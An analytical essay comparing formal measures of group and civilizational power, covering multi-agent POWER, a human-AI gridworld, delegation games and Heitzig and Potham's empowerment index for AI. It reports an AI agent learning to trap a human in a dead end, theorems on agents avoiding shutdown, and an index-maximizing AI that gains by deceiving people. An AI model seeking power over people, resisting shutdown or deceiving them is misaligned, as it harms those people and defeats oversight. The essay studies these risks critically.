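In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos, with Alex Turner as his mentor, worked out a POWER score for each member of a group. He starts with a team project in which every member has a goal for the finished product. You do as well as possible if your teammates carry out all your wishes, and as badly as possible if they sabotage everything you try. Usually they do neither, because they have their own goals, and Stavrianos measures your POWER against whatever they actually do.

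In his model, each player draws a private goal from a distribution that everyone knows, and then all the players act at the same time. A strategy specifies what a player does for each goal she might have. Player i's POWER is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a}\, f_i(t_i, a, \sigma_{-i})\Big],$$

where tᵢ is her goal, σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the other players, and fᵢ is the reward she can expect from action a if they follow those strategies. She chooses the best action for each goal separately, while the others carry on as before.

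If each agent's power is measured with the others' behavior held fixed, adding up the scores can greatly overstate what the agents can do together. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would go along with it. By this measure, each friend has absolute power over the order, because each could get any pizza. But there is only one order, so they could not all use that power at once.

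### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos proves a theorem about this overstatement for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to a constant c. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and it equals c exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof takes three steps. For any goal, a player's best action earns her at least as much as her actual strategy does, because a maximum is never below an average. The two are equal only if her strategy uses nothing but best actions. Averaging over her goals gives

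$$\mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma) \ge \mathbb{E}[r_i],$$

where rᵢ is the reward she actually gets. Adding this up over all the players gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{POWER}_i(\sigma) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big] = c.$$

The sum equals c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is responding as well as possible to the others.

Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Ruth and Sam each show heads or tails. Ruth wins 1 from Sam if the coins match, and Sam wins 1 from Ruth if they differ, so c is 0.

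| Ruth | Sam | Ruth's POWER | Sam's POWER | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses her coin | Tosses his coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shows heads | Tosses his coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always shows heads | Always shows heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top row is the equilibrium, where neither player can do better than break even. In the middle row, Sam could win every time by showing tails. In the bottom row, Ruth already wins every time and Sam could do the same by changing his play, so both score 1 even though only one of them can win any given round. A player's POWER depends only on how predictable the other player is. Ruth can therefore lower Sam's POWER by being less predictable, but she cannot raise her own by playing better.

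Stavrianos sees this as an example of a general principle he calls power-scarcity. As players become more skilled, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, so one player's POWER tends to come at another's expense. He has proved this only for games of pure conflict, and most dealings between people are not pure conflict. Trade, for example, can leave both sides better off.

One reader commented that the theorem was obvious, since in a zero-sum game better play by one side leaves the other less able to achieve its goals. Turner replied that the result had surprised him. He had expected the players' POWER to add up to the same constant however they played, and he had first tried defining POWER as the ability to get one's way despite everyone else's best efforts to prevent it. The reader was partly persuaded but raised the harder problem that the definition requires working out what the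 other players will do. Assuming an equilibrium solves part of this problem, but for a civilization that would mean finding an equilibrium among billions of people, and there may be many equilibria.

Another reader objected that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would force a varying quantity to be constant. He may be right about games, but the objection matters for a civilization. In any contest for a fixed prize, the sum of everyone's POWER would fall as the contestants became more competent, even if the prize and their chances of winning stayed the same.

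The definition also leaves out the power an agent can gain through commitment, because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who tears off her steering wheel in full view of the other has fewer options, but she wins because the other driver's best reply is now to swerve. States often use this kind of power in treaties and nuclear deterrence. Turner regards it as a separate problem.

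When all the players want the same thing, the opposite of pure conflict, Stavrianos suspects that each player's POWER equals the most she could have if everyone did as she wished. This can fail if the players don't coordinate on the best outcome. Suppose two factories each gain 2 if both adopt the better of two screw sizes, 1 if both adopt the worse one, and nothing if they differ. If both use the worse size, neither can gain by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1 when it could have 2.

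### A human and an AI on a grid

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for two agents with different goals. The agents, which represent a human and an AI that learns much faster, move around a small grid. For each agent, Harris draws a reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of the two agents' positions. The human first learns its best policy while the AI moves at random. Harris then freezes the human's policy and lets the AI learn its best response. He repeats this over many pairs of goals and records how well each agent does on average from each starting state. The human's score therefore measures how well its fixed policy does after the AI has adapted to it, and a different policy may do better.

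The smallest grid has nine cells and 81 states, one for each combination of the two agents' positions. When the human and the AI had identical goals, their POWER was identical in every state. The human scored slightly higher with itself in a corner and the AI in the centre (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because a capable ally makes better use of a central position. When Harris drew their goals independently, the correlation between their scores across the 81 states was about −0.5. States that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, although their goals were not chosen to conflict. The correlation between their scores rose to zero only when Harris correlated their goals by about 0.2.

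Harris calls this pattern misalignment by default, but part of it comes from how he assigned rewards. Each reward depends on both positions, so each agent cares where the other stands. If each cared only about its own cell, its POWER would depend only on its own position, because the agents can pass through each other on this grid. Every pairing of positions occurs once, so the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's would be exactly zero. The experiment therefore shows that agents with unrelated goals tend to conflict when each has preferences about what the other does. People often have such preferences, for example about their neighbours' noise or religion, but not about everything.

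Harris then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells, with 961 combinations of positions, and kept their goals independent. The scores were again negatively correlated. He next forbade the agents to occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other's way. What this did depended on how far ahead they looked:

- Short-sighted agents came into less conflict. Each had fewer moves available when the other was next to it, so both scored badly in the same states and both did better by keeping apart.
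- Far-sighted agents came into more conflict. The AI's POWER was highest where it was in a position to shut the human up in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as Harris made the agents more far-sighted.

So the amount of conflict depends on the layout of the world and the horizon as well as on the goals. Harris describes his results as existence proofs that rest on individual examples, and says that his hundreds of runs covered a tiny fraction of the possible settings. The AI's behavior while the human is learning also affected the results fairly strongly, but he did not study this systematically. The experiments also had only two agents, one of which never adapts, so they are far from representing a society.

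### One score for the whole group

One can score a group by treating it as a single agent whose reward is its members' average reward. For example, a hundred travellers at the crossroads must all take the same road. Each draws her own reward for each of the four towns, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the group goes to the town with the highest average reward.

A lone traveller scores 0.80. For the hundred, the average reward of any one town is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.289/√100 = 0.029. The best of four such averages lies about 1.03 standard deviations above the middle, so the group scores

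$$0.5 + 1.03 \times 0.029 = 0.53.$$

Averaging over people thus has the same effect as averaging did when one of the 1,000 variants of each condition was chosen at random. Adding options helps very little (see the table).

| Travellers | 4 towns | 1,000 towns | 1,000,000 towns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.503 | 0.509 | 0.514 |

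A hundred people choosing among a million towns score lower than one person choosing between two, who scores 0.67. Eight billion people choosing among four towns score 0.500003. A civilization with enormous freedom of choice would score almost the same as one with no choice.

The arithmetic is correct. If people's tastes have nothing in common, no collective decision can please them all much more than a random one would. But the low score is a poor measure of how many options a civilization has, and it depends on a few assumptions that a modeller could change.

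The travellers have to go together. If each could take her own road, everyone would reach her favourite town and the average would return to 0.80, however many travellers there were. People who disagree gain far more from choosing separately than from having extra options to choose from collectively. Many of a civilization's decisions can be made separately, such as what people eat or whom they marry, but others can't, such as how much carbon the atmosphere should hold.

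The group also maximises the average. A dictator who took everyone to his own favourite town would score 0.80 himself and leave the other 99 with 0.50 on average, for an overall average of 0.503. That is only 0.027 below the group's 0.53, so the measure barely distinguishes a group decision from a dictatorship.

The assumption that matters most is that people's goals are independent. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's rewards for the same town, and let each person's rewards follow a bell curve with the same spread as before. A group of n people then scores about

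$$0.5 + 0.297\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

| Correlation between people's goals | 100 people | 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.542 | 0.530 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.797 |

Any correlation between people's goals keeps the score from falling to 0.5. A very large population with a correlation of ρ scores the same as 1/ρ people with independent goals, so at a correlation of only 0.01, 8 billion people score the same as 100 independent ones. The real correlation is probably much higher for the biggest choices, since nearly everyone prefers peace to war and health to illness, but it may be close to zero for choices between two decent constitutions.

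Groups with the same correlation between goals can have different scores. Suppose that a hundred people have identical goals one time in ten and unrelated goals the rest of the time, which is how Harris mixed his two cases. The correlation is 0.1, as in the third row, but the group scores 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.56 instead of 0.60. If two people's goals are opposed, so that one's reward is always 1 minus the other's, their average reward is 0.5 whatever they choose and however many options they have. This is Stavrianos's constant-sum case, scored for the group.

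### Disagreement or poor cooperation

A group may score badly because its members want different things or because they work together badly, and these call for different remedies. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the two. They study people who each hand their decisions to a machine, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant, and ask how well the people fare when the machines deal with one another. They measure four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

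- Individual alignment is how closely a machine's preferences match those of the person it serves.
- Individual capability is how much of the reward within its reach a machine obtains, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how closely the machines' preferences match one another, or more exactly how close each comes to wanting the best average result.
- Collective capability is how far the machines manage to rise above the results that self-interest alone would produce.

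In one of their examples, two self-driving cars choose between the motorway and a beach road. Each car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, and loses 2 or 3 points if both take the same one. If each car could have an empty motorway, the average would be 6, which Sourbut and colleagues call the ideal welfare. The best achievable average is 4, when the cars take different roads, and they call this the maximal welfare. If each car chooses for itself, both take the motorway, since even a crowded motorway beats the beach road, and the average falls below 4. The gap between 6 and 4 comes from conflicting preferences. The further drop below 4 comes from a failure to cooperate, which the cars could fix by agreeing to take turns.

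The same split applies to the hundred travellers. Their ideal welfare is 0.80, because that is what each would get at her favourite town, and their maximal welfare is 0.53. If they failed to cooperate and picked a town at random, they would get 0.50. Disagreement therefore lowers their welfare by 0.27, and poor cooperation could lower it by only another 0.03. A hundred people with identical goals would lose nothing to disagreement but 0.30 by ending up at a random town. We can't tell from a single figure for group POWER which situation a civilization is in.

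Sourbut and colleagues prove that the closer collective alignment is to 1, the less the maximal welfare can fall below the ideal, and that the other three measures limit how far people fall short of the maximum. None of the four is enough alone. In one game they construct, every machine serves its owner perfectly, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as possible. In another, arbitrarily small mistakes by each machine move the group from the best result almost to the worst. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes, set three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. People's welfare rose with each measure, and alignment made more difference than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games.

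Even if individual alignment and both kinds of capability are perfect, people may not reach the highest average reward when their machines have different goals. The machines might give one person's interests more weight than the people's own measure of welfare does. The outcome will then be efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing, but it may favour the wrong people. This happens because preferences alone do not determine the size of a person's rewards, so anyone who averages rewards has to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes.

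Whether a more altruistic society has more POWER depends on how the modeller scales rewards. Suppose the hundred travellers come to care only about the group's average reward. Their goals are now identical, but the best town still gives an average reward of 0.53, so the group's POWER has not changed. If the modeller then rescales everyone's new rewards to have the same spread as the old ones, the group's POWER rises to 0.80.

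Sourbut and colleagues assume that each person has exactly one machine and takes no actions of her own, which fits few real societies. They also found alignment much easier to estimate from data than capability, because a group that always cooperates badly provides no evidence of how well it could do.

### Futures that no measure can rank

A civilization of like-minded people would avoid these problems, but some pairs of such civilizations still couldn't be ranked by power. Tarsney proves this for single agents. He defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. The agent picks the lottery with the best expected result for its goals. His only assumptions about those goals are that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent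 between all the outcomes.

Two positions are easy to compare when one offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the position that offers more, and never has a reason to avoid it. For example, the traveller's position before she blows up the bridge to D offers more than her position afterwards. Tarsney also considers a looser comparison that allows the outcomes to be relabelled first, so that roads to A, B and C count for more than roads to D and E. This comparison also has some predictive value, though less.

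But there is no complete ranking that an agent with random goals will tend to follow. The proof compares two kinds of control, shown here for four possible futures. One civilization can rule out any one future and leaves the other three to chance. Another can make any one future three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected value each civilization can attain for different kinds of goals.

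| Kind of goal | Can rule out one future | Can favour one future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One future is worthless, the others are perfect | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One future is perfect, the others are worthless | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |

People who are easy to please want to be able to avoid the one disaster, while people who are hard to please want to be able to aim for the one success. With independent uniform rewards, POWER happens to be equal for the two civilizations, and a slight change in the distribution could put either one ahead. Since Tarsney's assumptions allow goals arbitrarily close to those in either of the first two rows, no ranking can be right for both.

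This resembles a real disagreement about the long-run future. Someone who thinks most futures without a catastrophe would be about equally good should prefer a civilization that can reliably prevent catastrophes, while someone who thinks nearly all futures fall far short of the best one should care more about steering towards it. Forethought's viatopia, which aims to reach one of the best futures, fits the second view better. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about two civilizations and still disagree about which is more powerful, without either being mistaken.

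Tarsney's result doesn't apply when a civilization loses an option and gains nothing in return, because it has then lost power whatever its goals are. He admits that real choices are rarely this simple, because most open some possibilities and close others. Comparisons are also easy near the top of the scale, since an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes has at least as much power as any other. Applied to a civilization, this standard has the same drawback as coordinated capacity, because a dictatorship with obedient subjects would rank as high as a united people.

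### Whose goals to average over

If the ranking depends on the distribution of goals, somebody has to choose a distribution. Turner and colleagues try to avoid this choice with theorems that count permutations of the goals, and Thorstad (2026) criticises those theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He mainly disputes the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. That argument predicts how agents will behave, which a score for a civilization does not, but two of his objections apply to the score as well.

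Thorstad gives an example that he calls Dreamland. In the theorems, an agent that can be shut down tends to avoid it, because shutdown is a single state with no way out, whereas staying on offers many states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep in various ways. By the same count, most goals now favour going to Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then designers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. This reply seems right, but it gives up counting states, for the same reason that counting failed with the 4,000 variants of four conditions.

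Thorstad also objects that permuting an agent's goals reveals little about the agent. Someone who values a quiet life would value something else if her preferences were shuffled among the possible states of the world, but her actual preferences haven't been shuffled. Under most permutations of human goals, people would prefer famine to plenty as often as the reverse.

A natural alternative to drawing goals at random is to ask people what they want. For AI systems, Turner warns against reading the goals off the rewards used in training, in a note he later added to his own copy of Stavrianos's post. He now considers it a misconception that rewards specify an AI system's goals, since in training they mainly determine how strongly each example changes the system.

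If a modeller uses people's stated goals, the group's score becomes the highest average reward that living people could attain, given what they want today. This would be more realistic than a score based on random goals, but it would give no weight to options that nobody now wants. People may change their minds, and their descendants may want things that nobody has thought of yet. POWER averages over many possible goals to allow for this, so the modeller would need a distribution of the goals that people might come to have. A survey of current goals can supply only a starting point for that distribution.

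## One index from the power of every person

To compute POWER for a group, a modeller needs to know how far its members' goals agree, and nobody knows that for a civilization. An alternative is to count how many goals each person could attain, whichever goals she has, and then combine everyone's counts by an explicit rule. The most developed rule of this kind comes from Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposed it as an objective for AI systems that act among many people, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derived most of it from axioms. An AI system with this objective would prefer actions that leave people able to attain many different goals, with most weight on those who can attain least, and would not try to find out what anybody wants.

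Goal-attainment capability, C, measures how well person h could attain one goal g from state s. Individual power, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have, and the population index, P, combines everyone's individual power:

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ fulfils } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g \big(C_h^g\big)^{\zeta},\qquad P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

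Here s′ is the next state and γₕ is the person's discount factor. C is 0 if the world reaches a final state without fulfilling the goal. The number ζ (zeta) sets how much the formula favours reliable options, and ξ (xi) sets how much it favours the people with the least power.

### How well a person could attain a goal

A goal is a set of states that someone might want the world to be in, such as all the states in which she lives in town A. The world is either in one of those states or not, so capability runs from 0 to 1 for everybody. This prevents anyone from dominating the total by enjoying success far more than others do, a well-known problem for theories that add up happiness.

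The axioms require C to depend only on how likely each course of events is. C must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 once the person has attained it, and less than 1 before that. Until the goal is attained, C may depend only on the prospects for the next step, and it must rise smoothly as they improve. The independence axiom, which determines the form of C, requires that if two situations have the same chance of leading to some next state, that state has no bearing on which situation is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this condition to derive expected utility theory, and here their theorem makes C an increasing function of an expected value. The axioms do not determine which increasing function. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest one, which multiplies the expected capability at the next step by a discount factor, and call this a pragmatic choice.

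Like reachability, C is then the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for each step of delay. If the traveller at the crossroads takes a wrong road one time in ten, her capability for reaching A falls from 0.9 to 0.81 at a discount factor of 0.9. C includes such mistakes, unlike POWER and reachability, because it relies on a model of what a person with that goal would actually do, given her habits, errors and expectations of others. The calculation has everyone else behave as they would on average over all the goals they might have. C therefore requires a theory of human behaviour, which POWER does not, but it doesn't require guessing what any particular person wants.

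### From capabilities to bits

The requirements on individual power narrow its formula step by step.

| Requirement | What it forces |
| --- | --- |
| Only the list of capabilities matters, not which goal each belongs to. Power rises smoothly with each capability, and a goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect how they compare. | Power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal |
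| Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing | Unattainable goals add 0 to the sum |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Terms grow faster than in proportion to capability |
| Shrinking all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay would, changes no ranking | Each term is a power of C, with an exponent ζ above 1 |
| If a person acts in two worlds that don't affect each other, her power is the sum of her power in each | The outer function is a logarithm |

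The preference for reliability matters when options are uncertain. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has two effective goals, or 1 bit. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, one between A and B and the other between C and D, each of the four goals has a capability of 1/2. At ζ = 1 she still has 4 × 1/2 = 2 effective goals, or 1 bit, but at ζ = 2 she has 4 × 1/4 = 1 effective goal, or 0 bits.

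Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. With k possible outcomes, a person in full control has log₂ k bits, and a person whose outcome is fixed in advance has 0. If all k outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the exact negative of full control. At the crossroads, four reliable roads give the traveller 2 bits. Four roads that each end in a random town give her −2 bits, whereas her empowerment there was 0.

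In 2026 they also require every state, including the present one, to fulfil at least one possible goal, which conflicts with their other requirements. Some capability then always equals 1, so individual power cannot fall below 0. But delay can then never shrink every capability, so the axiom about delay never applies, and without it the other requirements do not determine the formula's exponent. Heitzig and Potham avoided the problem in 2025 by requiring only that every course of events eventually fulfil some goal, which allows individual power to be negative. The examples below follow the 2025 version and use only goals about outcomes.

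Because C allows for mistakes, extra options can lower a person's power. Suppose someone chooses among options that each achieve a different goal, and she is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With 4 options, her power is 1.6 bits. It peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 1,000, she picks the right one only 2 per cent of the time, and her power falls to −1.4 bits. An AI system that maximised individual power would therefore limit the number of options it offers people. Empowerment, by contrast, would keep rising with every added option.

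The choice of possible goals still affects the score, just as the choice of states does. Heitzig and Potham warn that the score can be distorted if some goals come in many more variants than others, and suggest a modeller could instead treat every possible state as a goal. The modeller then doesn't have to choose goals, but the score depends directly on the list of states, with all the difficulties of the 1,000 constitutions.

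### From one person to everybody

For the population index, the basic requirements are much the same. The index depends only on how much individual power people have and not on who has it. It rises if anyone's power rises, and a person with equal power in two situations does not affect how they compare. The index must therefore be an increasing function of a sum, with one term for each person. Further requirements fix the formula:

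- Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. Each person's term must therefore approach 0 as her power grows, and because terms rise with power, they must all be negative.
- Shrinking everybody's capabilities by the same factor changes no ranking. Only terms that are linear or exponential in bits have this property, and among those only −2^(−ξI) stays negative and approaches 0.
- If there is only one person and she acts in two unrelated worlds, the index is the sum of its values in each. This forces the logarithm.

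Heitzig and Potham call the requirement about the all-powerful person "disempowerment focus" because their main worry is people losing power. They also require that either moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the index, or some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. The formula has both properties, but neither is needed to derive it, because disempowerment focus and the rule about delay already exclude every alternative.

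At ξ = 1, a person with X effective goals adds 1/X to the sum, and the index is minus log₂ of the total. Three people with 2 bits each have four effective goals each, so the sum is 3/4 and the index is 0.42. The table compares this with simpler rules. Its last column gives the amount of power that would produce the same index if all three people had it. For n people and an index of P, that amount is (P + log₂ n)/ξ.

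| Bits of the three people | Sum | Average | Minimum | Population index | Equal-share equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −0.09 | 1.50 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −1.01 | 0.57 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.08 | 1.50 |
| 8, 8, 1 | 17 | 5.67 | 1 | 0.98 | 2.56 |

The sum and the average rank the first three groups equally, even though two people in the third group have no choices. The minimum ranks these three groups in the same order as the index, but it places 8, 8, 1 below 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 because it counts only the worst-off person. The index places 8, 8, 1 higher, since one person loses half a bit while the other two gain 6.5 bits each. The equal-share equivalent always lies between the minimum and the average. It moves towards the average as ξ approaches 0 and towards the minimum as ξ grows.

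For small changes, the exchange rate between two people is 2^(ξ × gap), where the gap is the difference between their empowerment, in bits. Yang and colleagues define a "local tradeoff action" as one by which an assistant increases its user's empowerment and reduces a bystander's. An assistant that maximised the plain sum of their bits would take any such action if the user gained more than the bystander lost. If it followed the index at ξ = 1 and the user was 3 bits ahead, the user would have to gain about 8 bits for every bit the bystander lost. Counted in options, taking one from a person with many at ξ = 1 requires giving at least two to someone equally well off, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

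An index that penalises unequal power can still favour unequal resources when resources are scarce and power grows faster than they do. Suppose an AI system divides money between two people, and each unit buys control over one yes-or-no feature of the world, so that power in bits is proportional to money. Heitzig and Potham show that the system would then split the money equally. But if power grows with the square of a person's resources and there is only one unit to share, the system gives it all to one person. One person then has 1 bit and the other has 0, for an index of −0.58. An equal split would give each a quarter of a bit, for a lower index of −0.75. With two units to share, an equal split scores higher than giving everything to one person.

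They also tested the objective in a simulation where a robot shared a small grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. With only one person on the grid, the simulation could not test the rule for combining different people's power.

### The last choice

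Heitzig and Potham prove a corollary about people who have very little power. Suppose someone has 1 bit of power, a single yes-or-no choice, and loses it. If k other people also have 1 bit each, and k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no increase in their power can make up for the loss.

At ξ = 1, no gain in one other person's power can make up for someone losing her last bit. Two people with 1 bit each add 1/2 each to the sum, which is then 1. If one of them loses her choice, she alone adds 1, and the other still adds more than 0 however powerful he becomes. The sum therefore rises above 1, and the index falls.

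They acknowledge that such strong protection may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, which is roughly that everybody should keep at least some sphere of choice of her own. They take this idea from Kotaro Suzumura and Pattanaik, one of the two economists behind the counting rule for menus. The defence is reasonable for two people, but the protection disappears quickly as the group grows. At ξ = 1, raising two others from 1 bit to slightly more than 2 bits each outweighs the loss. With a thousand others, a gain of about 0.0014 bits each is enough.

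For a civilization, the protection is very weak. If 8 billion people have 10 bits each and another person loses her last choice, the index recovers once each of the others gains about a ten-millionth of a bit. To protect one person who has 1 bit against any gain by 8 billion others who also have 1 bit, ξ would have to be about 33. The index would then be close to the minimum, and nearly every comparison would depend on the worst-off person in the world. No value of ξ both protects everyone's last choice and gives much weight to large gains for many people.

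Minimal rights usually concern particular matters, such as what a person believes or whom she marries. Individual power depends only on how many goals people can attain and how reliably, so a person's last bit of power could be a choice between tea and coffee. A modeller who wanted to protect particular freedoms would have to choose the list of goals accordingly.

### Why a larger civilization scores lower

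If n people all have the same individual power I, their terms add up to n × 2^(−ξI), and the index becomes

$$P=\xi I-\log_2 n.$$

This equation follows from Heitzig and Potham's formula, but they do not state it. Doubling the population lowers the index by one bit even if nobody's situation changes. The table uses ξ = 1.

| People | Index if everyone has 10 bits | Bits each person needs for an index of 0 |
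| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | −9.9 | 19.9 |
| 8 billion | −22.9 | 32.9 |

A lone prisoner who can attain exactly one goal scores 0, while a population of eight billion people who can each choose among about a thousand goals scores −22.9.

The cause is disempowerment focus, which requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the index unchanged. The index therefore cannot divide by the number of people, because the extra person would change the divisor. And if an all-powerful person adds exactly 0, everybody with less power must add something negative. Each new person therefore lowers the index, however well she lives, unless her power is unlimited. A world without people has an empty sum, which equals 0, and the index rises without limit as the sum approaches 0. The formula thus cannot distinguish a world of all-powerful people from an empty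 one, which is even odder than POWER's score of 0.5 for extinction.

The problem often does not arise for Heitzig and Potham's purpose. An AI system that compares two ways of helping the same hundred people subtracts log₂ 100 from both scores, so the term does not affect which scores higher. The term matters when the options involve different numbers of people, as in nearly every comparison between civilizations. Heitzig and Potham remark in both 2025 and 2026 that questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, may arise in very large contexts.

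A modeller could drop disempowerment focus and replace the sum with an average, which gives the equal-share equivalent from the earlier table. A population with 10 bits each would then score 10 at any size. Heitzig and Potham's other requirements for the index still hold, so this looks like the smallest change that would make civilizations of different sizes comparable. But this gives up the principle that people with great power have no influence on the score, since adding a very powerful person would now raise it.

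Neither version specifies how to treat people who die. If one of the weaker members of the group with 4, 1 and 1 bits dies, the result depends on whether she stays in the calculation.

| Treatment of the dead person | Population index | Equal-share equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the death | −0.09 | 1.50 |
| Removed from the calculation | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Kept, with 0 bits | −0.64 | 0.94 |

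If the modeller removes her, her death improves both scores, which is unacceptable in an objective for an AI system. Heitzig and Potham instead keep the person in the calculation in their example of a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. In the coma she can attain only one goal, staying alive, so she has 0 bits. If she can otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals, a far-sighted AI system gives her the pill only if the chance of her taking it is below about one in a million at each step. Treating death the same way would make the index fall whenever somebody with choices dies.

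That solution creates a problem about birth, because it seems arbitrary to count people after they die but not before they are born. Suppose a modeller lists 8 billion possible future people and gives each of them 0 bits. These people add 8 billion to the sum, while 8 billion living people with 10 bits each add only 8 million. The index is then −32.9, and raising everyone alive from 10 to 20 bits would increase it by about 0.001. Listing future people also means that every birth raises the index instead of lowering it. The modeller therefore has to take a position on whether creating people is good before using the index to compare two populations.

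The sum includes only people, which avoids a problem with the coordinated capacity of a mixed population, where adding AI systems raised the total while people's part shrank. The index can still rise while AI systems gain much more power than people do. In an example from 2025, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each controlling one aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches people can't use would only delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches and three have readable labels, then after ten boxes the person controls 30 aspects of the world and the robot 70. The index records only the person's gain. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether such a gap is a problem if people's power keeps rising too.

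### What people can attain only together

The index has no term for what people can do as a group. Return to the vault with two keys, and suppose that each holder is equally likely to want it open or shut. A holder who wants it shut always succeeds, and one who wants it open succeeds half the time. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, each has

$$I=\log_2\left(1^2+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\right)=0.32\text{ bits}.$$

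This equals her empowerment only because the probability is one half. The index is −log₂(0.8 + 0.8) = −0.68, and it does not include the full bit that the two have as a pair.

The index depends on who holds the keys. If one person holds both, her power is 1 bit. The other person has no influence and gets what she wants half the time, so her power is log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. So when one person takes control from the other, the index falls to −1.32, although the pair's coordinated capacity is still 1 bit.

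The index also rises when an arrangement helps people get their own way. With the two switches on the staircase, each person gets the light she wants only half the time, so each has −1 bit of power and the index is −2. If they agree to let a coin toss decide each evening whose wish counts, each succeeds three quarters of the time and has log₂(2 × 9/16) = 0.17 bits, which raises the index to −0.83. If one of them had sole control of the lamp, the index would be −1.32.

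But people can also do better because somebody has misled them. In another example, Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other succeeds for certain. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When each knows what the other will do, the stable result is that only one cooperates, which gives an index of −3.32 at ξ = 1 and ζ = 2. If an AI system leads each to believe that the other won't cooperate, both will cooperate, and the index rises to −1.83. A system that maximizes the index therefore has an incentive to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts.

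Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that, to include joint goals, one could define collective power for any group of people, based on how well the group could attain collective goals, and then compute the index from the power of every group. This resembles an effectivity function, which lists what each coalition can force. It would also distinguish a free society from an obedient one. Both might have the same power as a whole, but most of the smaller groups in the obedient society would have very little.

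For the vault, the groups are the two holders separately and the pair. Adding the pair's term of 1/2 raises the sum from 1.6 to 2.1, so the index falls from −0.68 to −1.07, even though the modeller has only counted something more that people can do. Disempowerment focus is again the cause, since adding any group with less than unlimited power lowers the index. If the terms are averaged instead of summed, including the pair raises the index from 0.32 to 0.51.

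The number of groups is a bigger obstacle. A population of n people contains 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is 1,023 for ten people and about a billion for thirty. Among 8 billion people, pairs alone would number about 3 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of the groups consist of strangers who will never meet and cannot plan together. The formula gives most weight to the weakest groups, so these would dominate the result.

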